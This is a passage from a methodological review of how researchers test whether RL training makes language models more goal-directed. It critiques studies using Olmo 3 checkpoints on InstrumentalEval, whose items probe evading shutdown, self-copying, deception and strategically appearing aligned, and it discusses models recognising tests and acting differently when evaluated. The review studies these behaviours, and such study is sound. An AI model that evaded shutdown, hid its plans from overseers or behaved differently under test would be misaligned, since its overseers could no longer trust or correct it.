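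Everitt and colleagues used four block-stacking tasks. In *Information Gathering*, the model builds the tallest two-block tower but learns the heights only through noisy measurements, which it can repeat without limit. In *Cognitive Effort*, it knows the heights and must divide the blocks into two towers as equal in height as possible. *Plan and Execute* also requires the model to build the towers, with a 20% chance that an action goes wrong and a 20% chance of a distracting passage from Wikipedia. The *Combined* task hides the heights again.

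The researchers tested each skill separately, such as estimating one block's height, listing possible arrangements, comparing them or building a given one. They then simulated the return that full use of these skills would produce. For *Information Gathering*, the simulation has four steps:

1. Take the true block heights from one of the model's actual runs.
2. Add to each height an error drawn from those the model made when estimating a single block was its whole task.
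3. Pick the two blocks that now appear tallest.
4. Record the true height of the tower they make.

Averaging 10,000 such simulations gives the full-capability return for the denominator, and random pairs of blocks give the baseline.

The researchers queried eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, so the models are now several generations old. Most did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then went ahead after measuring each one once. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only partly.

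Larger tasks produce longer conversations, so long context could have explained the drop. To check, the researchers led the Gemini models through the separate parts within one continuous conversation. The models generally did better than on the whole task, so context length didn't fully explain the drop.

The models ranked in roughly the same order in all four tasks, which is a form of consistency across situations that doesn't follow from accuracy. GPT-4o, for instance, built specified towers almost perfectly when that was its only task but did no better than other models on *Plan and Execute*. However, all four tasks involved stacking blocks, so the situations were much alike. The results also don't cover RL for reasoning. Everitt and colleagues tried reasoning models but could not evaluate them systematically, because the models often invented the environment's replies.

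The same idea can apply to a disposition. Suppose a model asks before 86% of irreversible deletions but only 63% of irreversible payments. In separate questions, it recognizes 95% of the deletions and 70% of the payments as irreversible. If it asks only when it recognizes that a step is irreversible, it asks in about 90% of recognized cases for both actions. The difference between 86% and 63% then comes from recognition, not disposition.

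The calculation depends on measuring ability accurately. Everitt and colleagues assume that the model understands how the parts of a task fit together and that short tasks require less commitment than long ones. If RL mainly teaches a model to combine skills it already had, tests of the separate skills won't measure the improvement, and GD will rise even though the model is no more committed to the goal. The ratio also becomes unstable for a weak model, because its best possible performance may be barely above chance.

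*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) evaluated eight agents that operate phones. General capability had a correlation of 0.906 with one safety score but only 0.239 with a conditional one. Conditioning seems to remove much of the correlation, though with eight agents the 95% confidence interval around 0.239 would run from about −0.56 to 0.81.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) agree that capability confounds measures based on behavior alone. They changed the situation in ways that left its difficulty unchanged, rather than estimating capability. GPT-OSS-20B had to navigate to a goal on a grid, and the researchers reflected, rotated or transposed the grid, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes significantly affected performance. But the model's accuracy fell on larger grids and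 on grids with more walls, as expected of a model with limited capability.

The study also found an inconsistency that limited capability explains less well. The model always collected a key when it needed one to open a door. Removing the door made the task easier, but the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went toward the key. The study also looked for plans and maps in the model's internal activity. It covers only one model and doesn't compare training methods.

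Scoring models relative to their ability makes competence a less likely explanation for differences between them, to the extent that the tester has measured the relevant skills. Models with different pretraining may still use their skills to different degrees for reasons unrelated to RL. A scaffold can also affect performance on the whole task more than on its parts, and training on similar games could produce a high score through practice.

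### Raising the base model's accuracy at test time

In the remaining method, the tester gives the model without RL more attempts, or samples from it differently, until it is as accurate as the RL-trained model, and then compares how consistent the two are. Ideally, they share a base model, so that pretraining can't explain a difference in consistency. If they don't, the method equalises only their accuracy, and the other differences that come from their histories remain.

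The idea comes from a dispute over what RLVR adds. According to Wang and Heckel's summary, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) argued that RLVR improves how a model samples its answers without introducing new patterns of reasoning. A common measure for such questions is pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, its probability of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

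Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of solving each of 80 tasks in a set of 100, and no chance on the rest. After RL, it has a 90% chance of solving each of 60 tasks and no chance on the other 40.

| Model | 1 attempt | 11 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 8% | 55% | 80% |
| RL-trained | 54% | 60% | 60% |

In this invented case, RL makes the model far more accurate on a single attempt, but the base model can solve more tasks if it gets enough attempts. RL has made some existing solutions reliable and lost others. If the RL-trained model stayed ahead for every number of attempts k, the same reasoning would suggest that it had learned to solve tasks that the base model could not solve, or solved too rarely for anyone to sample a solution in practice.

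Wang and Heckel object that a base model may do badly because the task is unfamiliar. They cite Hochlehnert and colleagues, who found that RLVR helped base models considerably but brought little further gain to models already fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning. A difference in familiarity could also explain this pattern. Using a large k doesn't settle whether it does, because more attempts give a base model unfamiliar with the format more chances to produce it by luck. It would help to compare the models after a short, equal introduction to the format, with the checks described above.

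In the table, 11 attempts bring the base model to about the accuracy that the RL-trained model reaches in one. This matches the models' average accuracy but doesn't make them equally reliable on each task. If the tester repeats the procedure, the base model's two sets of 11 attempts give the same result, solved or unsolved, in 66% of cases, compared with 89% for two single attempts by the RL-trained model.

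How the tester picks among the attempts can change the behavior too. A checker that keeps the first successful attempt also selects for any behavior that correlates with success. Suppose a model asks for confirmation in 60% of its attempts, and that it succeeds in 30% of the attempts where it asks, perhaps because no user replies, and 50% of the others. It then asks in only 47% of its successful attempts, so the checker makes the model look bolder without any training. A majority vote needs no checker, but it raises agreement between runs by design.

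Sharpened sampling also needs no checker. If p(x) is the probability of a complete response x, the tester samples responses in proportion to p(x)^α, with α above 1, which makes likely responses more likely. Lowering the temperature does this one token at a time, which can give a different result. Suppose a model asks before acting 40% of the time, always in the same words, and goes ahead without asking 60% of the time, split evenly over six ways of doing so. With α = 2, the single way of asking has a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and the six others together have 6 × 0.1² = 0.06, so the model asks 73% of the time. Halving the temperature at the first token, where the model chooses between the two actions, makes it ask only 31% of the time. Sharpening over complete responses therefore favors an action with few possible wordings, whatever the model's disposition.

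If the boosted base model were as consistent across situations as the RL-trained one, the tester could conclude that the base model already contained the behavior and that RL may only have made it the default. This would count against the claim that reward created a new disposition to pursue one outcome. RL would still have a total effect, because the base model would behave inconsistently under ordinary sampling. The tester would also have to rule out that the selection procedure produced the consistency, by applying it to the control situations and to the RL-trained model.

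The opposite result would be more informative if the models shared a base. Suppose the boosted base model is as accurate as the RL-trained model and its runs agree with each other as often, but its choices are less consistent across dissimilar situations. Neither higher accuracy nor narrower output would then easily explain the RL-trained model's advantage. The advantage could still come from familiarity with the test or from other material the model saw between pretraining and the end of RL.

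The method requires many attempts on the long tasks that the claim about long-horizon RL concerns. If a base model has a 90% chance of getting each of 50 dependent steps right, it completes the whole task in about 0.5% of attempts. A 50% chance of at least one success requires about 134 complete attempts, and each has to start from the same state with the same tools. For most agent tasks, a tester can match accuracy this way only on short exercises.

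The four methods need different materials and leave different explanations open:

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Explanations it weakens | Explanations that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability adjustment | Scores for many models from many families | Consistency gap at equal capability | Competence, with a risk of bias | Pretraining, elicitation, scaffold, narrower output, familiarity |
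| Equal preparation | Open weights and neutral practice data | Consistency after equal practice | Familiarity, elicitation | Pretraining, narrower output, changes caused by the preparation |
| Scoring against ability | Results on a whole task and its parts | Share of its ability that a model uses | Competence in the skills tested | Pretraining, scaffold, familiarity, untested skills |
| Matching at test time | Many samples and a way to select or sharpen them | Base model's consistency at the RL model's accuracy | Competence, and narrower output if agreement between runs also matches | Familiarity, effects of selection, and pretraining unless the base is shared |

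## Comparing checkpoints from one training history

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) compared RL-trained with preference-tuned language models to see which were more likely to pursue instrumental goals. These are intermediate goals, such as avoiding shutdown, acquiring resources or hiding plans from an overseer, that help with almost any final goal. Even after an adjustment for capability, any difference between the two groups may be due to pretraining rather than RL.

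Checkpoints from one training history avoid that problem. With Olmo 3, for example, a tester can run the same items on one model as it goes through SFT, DPO and RLVR. Architecture, size and pretraining are the same at each of these checkpoints and can't explain a change between them. Other problems remain:

- Capability still changes along the way, and may carry part of the effect.
- The stages come in a fixed order. RLVR starts from the DPO model, so the comparison gives the effect of RLVR after DPO. If RLVR merely undid something that DPO had done, a model without DPO would not show the same change.
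- Each stage combines new data with a new objective. When behavior changes between SFT and DPO, either the preference objective or the new examples could be responsible.
- There is usually only one run, and a second run with different random seeds might have ended elsewhere.

### Sixteen checkpoints of Olmo 3

In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) used InstrumentalEval, a benchmark by He and colleagues, to follow the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model through its later training. They tested one checkpoint after SFT, one after DPO, 13 during RLVR and the final release. The benchmark has 76 tasks on evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, self-copying, hiding unwanted behavior, strategically appearing aligned, and deception. In one task, the model is organizing a climate conference and learns that skeptics may disrupt it. The prompt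 asks for its plan, including any steps that "humans may not immediately notice".

GPT-4o judged each response on a scale from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.5 or more counted as instrumental. Eight of the 16 checkpoints show the overall course:

| Checkpoint | Instrumental responses | Items out of 76 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 25.0% | 19 |
| DPO | 38.2% | 29 |
| RLVR step 100 | 36.8% | 28 |
| RLVR step 200 | 46.1% | 35 |
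| RLVR step 450 | 35.5% | 27 |
| RLVR step 800 | 22.4% | 17 |
| RLVR step 1375 | 17.1% | 13 |
| Final release | 11.8% | 9 |

A tester who compared the SFT checkpoint only with the step-200 checkpoint would report that the rate rose by 21 points, but one who compared it only with the final release would report that the rate fell by 13 points.

Alparslan and colleagues describe a rise during DPO and early RLVR, followed by a decline. The data support the decline better than the RLVR part of the rise. The rate was already 38.2% before RLVR began, and eight of the nine RLVR checkpoints up to step 450 lie between 34.2% and 40.8%, with only step 200 higher. The series therefore looks more like a plateau at about 37%, followed by a fall that starts after step 450. Since RLVR started from the DPO model, the best estimate of its total effect is the difference between the DPO checkpoint and the final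 release, a fall of 26 percentage points.

### Testing the change item by item

Every checkpoint answered the same 76 items, so a tester can count how many changed and in which direction. Between SFT and the final release, 13 items went from instrumental to not instrumental and 3 went the other way. The other 60 stayed the same and carry no information about direction. If training had no overall effect, each of the 16 changed items would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of 3 or fewer going in a given direction is

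(1 + 16 + 120 + 560) / 2¹⁶ = 697 / 65,536 ≈ 0.011

Doubling this to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.02. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test.

The paper doesn't give the same counts for DPO against the final release, but the totals, 29 instrumental items after DPO and 9 at the end, limit what they can be. The evidence for a decline would be weakest if none of the 9 were among the 29, so that 29 items changed one way and 9 the other. Even then, p would be about 0.002. The evidence that the rate fell during RLVR is therefore stronger than the evidence that it ended below the SFT level.

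Between SFT and step 200, 22 items became instrumental and 6 stopped being so, which gives a p-value of about 0.004. But this was the most extreme of 15 comparisons with SFT, and selecting the most extreme makes a small p-value more likely. The Bonferroni correction multiplies the p-value by 15, giving about 0.06. That correction is too strict here because neighboring checkpoints resemble one another, but some of the peak could easily be luck. The paper's regression has a related weakness because its slope changes at step 200, the highest point in the data. Between SFT and DPO, 18 items became instrumental and 8 stopped being so, which gives a p-value of about 0.08.

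The published p-values for the decline from SFT to the end also need care. The abstract gives 0.015 for a paired t-test and 0.03 for a Wilcoxon test, which uses ranks, but the main text gives 0.009 and 0.02. The main text also describes both tests as one-sided, so they test only for a decrease. A two-sided test is safer because the usual argument about instrumental goals predicts an increase. If all four values are one-sided, doubling them to get two-sided values leaves three below 0.05.

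Alparslan and colleagues also tested the 32-billion-parameter model after SFT and at the end of training. Its rate fell from 35.5% to 22.4%, with 17 items changing in that direction and 7 in the other (exact p of about 0.06). That fits the result for the smaller model, but two checkpoints aren't enough to tell whether the larger model's rate plateaued or peaked between them.

InstrumentalEval measures how often a behavior occurs, not how consistently. The step-800 checkpoint's rate of 22.4% is close to the 25.0% after SFT, yet the verdict differed on 22 of the 76 items, with 12 changing from instrumental to non-instrumental and 10 changing the other way. Some of those changes may be noise in the responses or the judging, but we can't estimate that noise because each checkpoint answered each item only once.

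### Other reasons for the decline

The study limited responses to 1,024 tokens, which is short for a reasoning model. The rate may have fallen partly because this limit cut off more responses as RLVR went on. By comparison, *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) allowed the Olmo 3 Think checkpoints 12,000 tokens.

The judging is another reason for doubt. Gemini 2.0 Flash rescored all the responses and agreed with GPT-4o on 68.75% of them on average, ranging from 55.3% at step 200 to 88.2% at the final release. Part of this pattern is due to chance, which would produce 50% agreement at step 200 and 79% at the end if both judges flagged the same share of responses. Corrected for chance on that assumption, agreement (κ) is about 0.10 at step 200 and 0.43 at the end. At the supposed peak, the judges agreed on which responses were instrumental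 only slightly more often than chance would produce. Recomputing the whole curve with Gemini's scores would be a better check than the agreement rates.

Alparslan and colleagues paid most attention to the wording of the prompts, some of which openly invite harmful behavior. The prompts were the same for every checkpoint, so wording could help explain a change between checkpoints only if the model's sensitivity to it changed during training. They found that features of the wording explained about 15% of the variation in scores, and that the effect of a harmful tone had no steady direction over the training run.

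They also removed from the scores the patterns that predicted a prompt's tone, and the decline remained. This second check is weak because the removal left the average score unchanged to three decimals at all 16 checkpoints. That suggests the procedure could not have changed the averages, whatever caused the decline.

### Which stage changed other behaviors most

Latif and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on harmful requests from two benchmarks, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each final answer gave substantive help. Olmo 3 has a Think branch and an Instruct branch, which start from the same base model and then go through separate stages:

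| Checkpoint | Unsafe answers, SORRY-Bench | Unsafe answers, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, after DPO | 12.2% | 18.2% |
| Think, after RL | 7.6% | 15.3% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, after DPO | 5.3% | 8.9% |
| Instruct, after RL | 3.9% | 9.8% |

SFT made by far the largest difference in both branches. DPO then raised the unsafe rate by 2 to 4 points, and RL lowered it in three of the four comparisons. The InstrumentalEval results for the Think branch also rose at DPO and fell during RLVR. This agreement is some evidence for the pattern because the two studies used different prompts, judges and response limits.

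The drop from base to SFT coincides with a change of prompt format, since the base model received raw text to complete and the later checkpoints used chat templates. The small changes are also uncertain. Latif and colleagues ran the Instruct SFT checkpoint twice on SORRY-Bench with the same settings and no sampling randomness, and got unsafe rates of 3.0% and 3.9%. The two runs gave identical text for only 63% of the prompts. RL's effects in the Instruct branch, −1.4 points on SORRY-Bench and +0.9 on AILuminate, are close to that 0.9-point difference between runs. Its effects in the Think branch are larger, at −4.6 and −2.9 points.

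Changing the judge altered the compliance rates much more than the order of the checkpoints, so the direction of a change is more trustworthy than the rates themselves. SORRY-Bench's own judge rated the Think model as complying with 34.9% of that benchmark's requests after SFT, 46.3% after DPO and 34.6% after RL. These figures are roughly four times those from Claude Haiku as judge, but they rise and fall at the same stages.

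The same weights can also behave differently in different modes. Latif and colleagues found that unsafe answers from Qwen3 models were 1.7 to 9.1 points more common with reasoning mode on than off. The largest of these increases exceeds any change from DPO or RL in either Olmo branch. Comparing a checkpoint that reasons before answering with one that doesn't is therefore unfair, even if they share a training history.

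Five other Olmo 3 variants were trained with RL directly from the base model. On SORRY-Bench, the base model's unsafe rate was 39.0%. The rate was 10.3% for the variant trained on instruction following, 20.2% for a mixture, 25.7% for code, 35.1% for mathematics and 55.7% for the variant called General. All five started from the same model and received the same broad kind of training, so differences in their tasks and rewards probably explain most of the 45-point spread. Someone who knew only that a model had received RL could not predict whether its unsafe rate had gone up or down.

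#### How the model weighs evidence

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, measured how models weigh conflicting sources. In their test, four people in a workplace chat disagree about a number, such as a company's customer retention, and the model has to give its own estimate. If the model's estimate is ŷ, one analyst's figure is a and the average of the other sources is c, the analyst's influence is

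(ŷ − c) / (a − c)

This measure is 0 if the model gives the same figure as the others and 1 if it gives the analyst's figure. If the analyst says 50%, the others say 80% and the model answers 59%, the measure is 0.7.

The researchers varied how the analyst supported the figure. Methodology discrimination is how much more influence the analyst has with a suitable method than with technical jargon that doesn't fit the task. Olmo 3 Think scored 0.44 after SFT, 0.39 after DPO, 0.53 after a first round of RLVR and 0.61 after a second. The largest change came with the first round of RLVR. The score fell after DPO, although Pradhan and Goley call the rise monotonic. All four checkpoints had the same sampling settings and a limit of 6,000 tokens.

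Numerical discrimination compares valid statistics with impossible ones, such as a 95% confidence interval of 74.97–75.03% from 2,400 customer accounts, which is more than 50 times too narrow. This measure rose only from 0.02 after SFT to 0.06 at the end of training.

This is the Olmo result that comes closest to measuring consistency across situations. When the final model had only the analyst's claim to review, it identified the impossible interval 97% of the time. Yet in the group chat, it gave an analyst with impossible statistics almost as much influence as one with valid statistics. The review test covered only the final model, so we can't tell whether the gap between the two settings grew or shrank during training. Numerical discrimination was low at every stage, which suggests that no stage taught the model to check the numbers when combining several sources.

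#### Recall of paired items

In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) gave models a list that paired names with tasks, followed by distracting text, and asked which task belonged to one of the names. The base version of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 failed on 194 of 400 trials. Failures fell to 58 after SFT, 49 after DPO and 48 after RLVR, so nearly all the improvement came with SFT.

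They also followed an Olmo 3 model trained with RL on code directly from its base. Over 2,400 steps, its recall with ten pairs fell from 59% to 51%. With 300 trials per checkpoint, the drop is about two standard errors if the trials were independent. It comes from a single run, and some of the data behind it are not public. Still, it is a reminder that RL on one kind of task can make a model worse at another, so capability doesn't necessarily rise with reward during an RL run.

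#### The starting point of the series

Put side by side, the four measures seem to disagree about which stage matters:

| Measure | Base | SFT | DPO | Final RL checkpoint | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental responses, Olmo 3 Think 7B | not tested | 25.0% | 38.2% | 11.8% | RLVR |
| Unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench, Olmo 3 Think 7B | 39.0% | 8.9% | 12.2% | 7.6% | SFT |
| Methodology discrimination, Olmo 3 Think | not tested | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.61 | RLVR |
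| Recall failures, OLMo 2 7B | 48.5% | 14.5% | 12.3% | 12.0% | SFT |

RL appears to be the most important stage only in the two studies that left out the base model. If they had included it, SFT might have made the largest difference there too. A series that starts at SFT can show what RL added to an already tuned model, but not that RL mattered more than the training before it.

### Crossing model size with post-training

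Comparing stages within one model doesn't show whether the same training would affect a larger one differently. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) addressed this in *Is Capability a Liability?* by crossing size with post-training (all the training after pretraining). They had found that more capable models made worse forecasts of series that grow explosively and then collapse, such as an epidemic that ends when the authorities intervene. Among 27 models, the rank correlation between capability and forecast quality was −0.62 on simulated epidemics and +0.61 on series that grew in a straight line before a similar drop.

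The capable models in that sample differed from the others in size, architecture, training data and post-training. To separate the effects of size and post-training, Merrill and colleagues used the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 at both 70 and 405 billion parameters. All four models forecast the same 100 simulated epidemics and 100 linear series. They scored each forecast with the continuous ranked probability score, which compares the whole forecast distribution with the outcome and is higher for worse forecasts.

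At the longest horizon, larger size and post-training each made the epidemic forecasts worse, and together they did more harm than their separate effects would suggest. Post-training multiplied the error by at least ten for 41% of the epidemics at 70 billion parameters and 63% at 405 billion. It had no such effect on linear series without a crash. Testing only the smaller pair of models would have understated how often post-training caused errors this large in the larger pair.

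Merrill and colleagues do not attribute this to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), because the step from base to instruct combines RLHF with the rest of post-training. Separating their effects would require checkpoints from between the stages. The comparison between model sizes is weaker than the comparison between base and instruct models. Each instruct model shares a training history with its base model, but the 70- and 405-billion-parameter models came from separate pretraining runs, so the effect of size includes anything else that differed between those runs.

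The same design would suit a study of consistency, where too an effect found in a 7-billion-parameter model may not hold in much larger ones. The forecasting result concerns accuracy, so it shows only that some effects depend on model size.

### When the model starts to recognize the test

A model's behavior on a test can change during a training run because the model gets better at noticing that it is being tested. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that this evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an RL run focused on capabilities.

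Suppose a model asks before an irreversible step 60% of the time when it believes the situation is real and 95% of the time when it suspects a test, and these rates stay the same throughout training. If it suspects a test in 2% of test runs, it asks in 60.7% of them. If that share rises to 20.6%, it asks in 67.2%, and agreement between runs rises from 52% to 56%. A tester would record the model as more cautious and more consistent, although its behavior in real situations had not changed.

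Test awareness can make a model look more or less consistent across situations. If the model suspects a test in 41.2% of the deletion tasks and in none of the payment tasks, average awareness is again 20.6%, but it now asks before 74% of deletions and 60% of payments. The model looks less consistent because the deletion tasks are easier to recognize as artificial.

Something like this might have contributed to the decline on InstrumentalEval, where many prompts make it almost obvious what is being tested. Alparslan and colleagues raise a similar possibility about the tasks on strategically appearing aligned. They say a lower score on those tasks could mean that the model reasons deceptively less often, or only that it is less likely to express such reasoning.

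To check whether test awareness explains a rise in consistency, the tester can write a realistic and an obviously artificial version of each situation and run both at every checkpoint. If consistency rises only in the artificial versions, awareness is a likely explanation. This is better than dropping every run in which the model mentions a test. Awareness is a result of training, so selecting on it can bias the comparison just as selecting on capability does. Dropping those runs also leaves in the ones where the model suspects a test without saying so. The tester should also report how often each checkpoint mentions a test.

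### Plotting consistency against capability

With enough checkpoints, a tester can plot consistency against capability instead of against training steps. Each checkpoint is one point, connected to the next in training order, with a mark where RL begins. The capability score should come from tasks that aren't used for the consistency score. Otherwise, a lucky set of runs would raise both scores. Several checkpoints from shortly before and shortly after the start of RL are more useful than many from the end of training.

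Plotting consistency against capability for checkpoints from before and during RL can show whether consistency rises at the same rate in both stages. If RL affects consistency only by making the model more capable, the RL checkpoints should continue along the earlier curve. If RL also has a direct effect, they may depart from that curve.

Some scores bend without any such effect. Suppose a model has the same chance of solving every task, and the tester measures agreement between runs:

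| Checkpoint | Stage | Accuracy | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SFT | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | SFT | 60% | 52% |
| 3 | RL | 70% | 58% |
| 4 | RL | 80% | 68% |
| 5 | RL | 90% | 82% |

Agreement rises by 0.2 points for each point of accuracy during SFT and by a full point during RL. But all five agreement values come from the same formula, 1 − 2p(1 − p), which is flat near 50% accuracy and steep near 100%, and RL happened to take the model through the steeper part. After correction for chance, κ is 0 at every checkpoint and the difference in slope disappears.

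Now suppose the tester uses a better score, the share of paired situations in which the model makes the same choice. During SFT, capability rises from 40 to 60 and the score rises from 50 to 58, or 0.4 points per point of capability. RL then raises capability to 75. At the same rate, the score would reach 64, but the tester measures 76. If that rate would have held, the gain in measured capability doesn't explain the extra 12 points.

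This would count against the simplest rival explanation, that RL-trained models are more consistent only because they are more competent. Pretraining couldn't explain the 12 points either, since every checkpoint shares it. But other explanations would remain. RL may have taught skills that the capability test doesn't cover, narrowed the model's output or made it better at recognizing tests. The RL data may also have included tasks resembling the test situations, in which case SFT on the same tasks might have had the same result.

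The timing of the bend can help identify its cause. RL often starts with a new prompt format and a new response limit, and a model can adapt to those within a few steps. A jump right at the start of RL that then levels off looks more like this adaptation than like a disposition that grows with continued reward. A slow departure from the earlier curve would fit a growing disposition better, though the model could also be slowly becoming familiar with the RL tasks.

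The tester also has to know how much the curve normally moves within a training stage. In the Olmo 3 run, the instrumental rate rose by 12 points between steps 175 and 200, in the middle of a stage. If a consistency score were equally noisy, a 12-point departure from its trend at the start of RL would be unremarkable. The tester can check this by fitting the same two lines around several other points, as if RL had begun there, and counting how often a bend of that size appears. Neighboring checkpoints share nearly all their training, so fourteen checkpoints from one RL run show how the score changed during that run but are not fourteen independent tests of RL.

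RL could have had a total effect even without a bend. If the score in the example had reached only 64, it would still have risen 6 points during RL, along with capability.

A bend at the start of Olmo 3's RLVR couldn't support the claim about long-horizon RL either, because that stage rewards single responses. To test that claim, researchers would need to switch a run from short to long episodes partway through and compare it with a copy that continued on short episodes for the same number of steps.

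## Removing, replacing or lengthening the RL stage

A copy of the model that skips the RL stage misses the stage's tasks, practice and weight updates as well as its reward. Comparing that copy with the RL-trained one measures the total effect of the stage, but does not show whether the reward, the practice or the extra computation made the model more consistent.

A better control keeps most of the stage and changes one ingredient. Each row below is a copy of the same starting model:

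| What the copy gets | Same tasks | Practice on its own attempts | Role of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | no | no | none |
| SFT on demonstrations | yes | no | none |
| SFT on the starting model's successes | yes | yes, from a fixed set | selects the examples |
| SFT on the RL-trained model's outputs | yes | no | shaped the model being imitated |
| RL with rewards unrelated to the answers | yes | yes | present but uninformative |
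| RL | yes | yes | full |

The tester can give every copy except the first the same number of weight updates. Computing power is harder to match because RL also uses a lot of it to generate attempts.

### Imitating correct solutions to the same problems

In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) compared RL with SFT by training two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat-tuned model, on the same 200 questions. Both copies had a search tool. The SFT copy imitated 200 expert search sequences, which the researchers built from the dataset's annotations of the relevant paragraphs. The RL copy made its own attempts and got a reward only for a correct final answer.

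Half of the training questions compared two things, so the agent could look up each one separately. The rest were bridge questions, such as asking for the nationality of a film's director, where the second search depends on the result of the first. In the test, each model had 64 attempts at every question, with up to five rounds of search per attempt. The entries are the numbers of questions, out of 100, that a model solved at least once:

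| Questions | Starting model | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Comparison | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Bridge | 77 | 73 | 81 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL widened the range of bridge questions the agent could solve, while SFT narrowed it. But the individual changes are small. RL gained 5 bridge questions and lost 1 (p of about 0.22 in the exact McNemar test), and SFT gained 3 and lost 7 (p of about 0.34). When the two are compared directly, the RL copy solved 9 questions that the SFT copy didn't, and the SFT copy solved 1 that the RL copy didn't (p of about 0.02). The data therefore support a difference between the two methods better than they support a gain from RL or a loss from SFT. These p-values account for chance in the choice of questions, but not in the training runs.

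The researchers attribute the difference to the learning signal because both copies saw the same problems, but the training differed in other ways too. The RL copy made 16,000 attempts, eight per question on each of ten passes through the 200 questions, while the SFT copy learned from 200 demonstrations. The demonstrations also came from annotations, so they may have been quite unlike the model's own searches. Training another SFT copy on the starting model's own successful searches would help separate the effect of reward from the effect of unfamiliar examples.

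Besides success, Zhai and colleagues measured the diversity of the agents' strategies. This is relevant to how repeatable the agents' behavior is in search tasks, but not to whether it carries over to other kinds of task. Their further analysis suggests that RL mainly improved how the agent used the information it found, rather than what it searched for. The 64 attempts per question would also be enough to calculate κ for each copy. To measure consistency across situations, the researchers could record whether each copy confirms a finding before relying on it, in search questions and in different tasks such as editing a spreadsheet.

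### Copying the RL-trained model's behavior

SFT on an RL-trained model's outputs can pass on habits that the model learned through RL. Suppose the starting model makes the same choice in 56% of paired situations, the RL-trained model does so in 78%, and a copy trained by SFT on the RL-trained model's outputs reaches 76%. The small gap between the last two doesn't show that the reward was unnecessary. If the RL-trained model asks before every irreversible step, its transcripts contain many examples of asking, and the copy learns to ask from them. Keeping only transcripts with correct answers doesn't help, because they contain the same habit.

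This kind of training, called distillation, can show that a disposition passes from one model to another through text, but it can't show that the disposition would have arisen without RL. The same caution applies to public models such as the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models. A tester might list them as having had SFT and no RL, although they learned from the outputs of an RL-trained model.

Suppose now that another copy, trained on the starting model's own successes, reaches only 60%. Practice on successful examples would then explain 4 of the 22 points. This is a fairer imitation control, but it still uses the reward to choose the examples. The connection is close enough to write down. Let π(x) be the probability that the model gives response x, and let r be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The direction in which to change the weights to raise the expected reward is

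∇E[r] = E[r ∇log π(x)]

Failed attempts add nothing to this average, and each success adds the same change that SFT on it would. The first update of SFT on a model's own successes therefore points in the same direction as a simple RL update. The two methods diverge later because RL keeps collecting new attempts from the changing model and usually also makes below-average attempts less likely.

If a copy trained only on the starting model's successful attempts became as consistent as the RL-trained one, the tester could conclude that fresh attempts and penalties for failure weren't needed. To remove the reward altogether, the tester can train another copy on the starting model's attempts without checking whether they succeeded. The average change is then E[∇log π(x)], which is zero at the start, so any large shift in behavior would come from repeated training on a limited set of examples.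 The tester should also compare behavior in the successful attempts with behavior in the unfiltered set, since choosing successes can select for boldness or caution.

### Rewards unrelated to the answer

A copy can also go through the RL procedure with rewards that don't depend on its answers. It then sees the same prompts, makes its own attempts and gets the same number of updates. If it becomes as consistent as the properly rewarded copy, the content of the reward can't have caused the change in consistency.

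In principle, the effects of random rewards should cancel out. Many of the studies here use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several attempts at each question and compares each attempt's reward with the group average. If the rewards are random, every attempt is equally likely to be above average, so training doesn't consistently favor any kind of answer.

In practice, GRPO also clips its updates. Once training has moved a token's probability by more than a set fraction, say 20%, it stops pushing that token further in the same direction. A token at 5% reaches its upper limit at 6%, but a token at 90% never reaches its limit, which would be 108%. Clipping therefore restricts increases for unlikely tokens more than for likely ones, which may narrow the output. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), clipped updates with random rewards mainly change the entropy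 of the model's outputs. A random-reward copy could therefore score differently on agreement between runs even though it learned nothing about the task from its rewards.

#### The dispute over spurious rewards

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained models with random or incorrect rewards. Models such as Qwen2.5-Math still became substantially more accurate, according to *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026). This suggested that the rewards might be bringing out what the model could already do. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes such results to contamination, meaning that the model had already seen the test questions in training, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* argues that these rewards activate memorized answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation*, however, reports that none of its training datasets appear among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math, and concludes that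 contamination doesn't affect its data.

Whichever explanation is right, the effect of an uninformative reward seems to depend on what the starting model already contains, so a tester should try this control on more than one model family.

The name "spurious reward" also covers rewards that are far from uninformative. *Reasoning or Memorization?* uses three:

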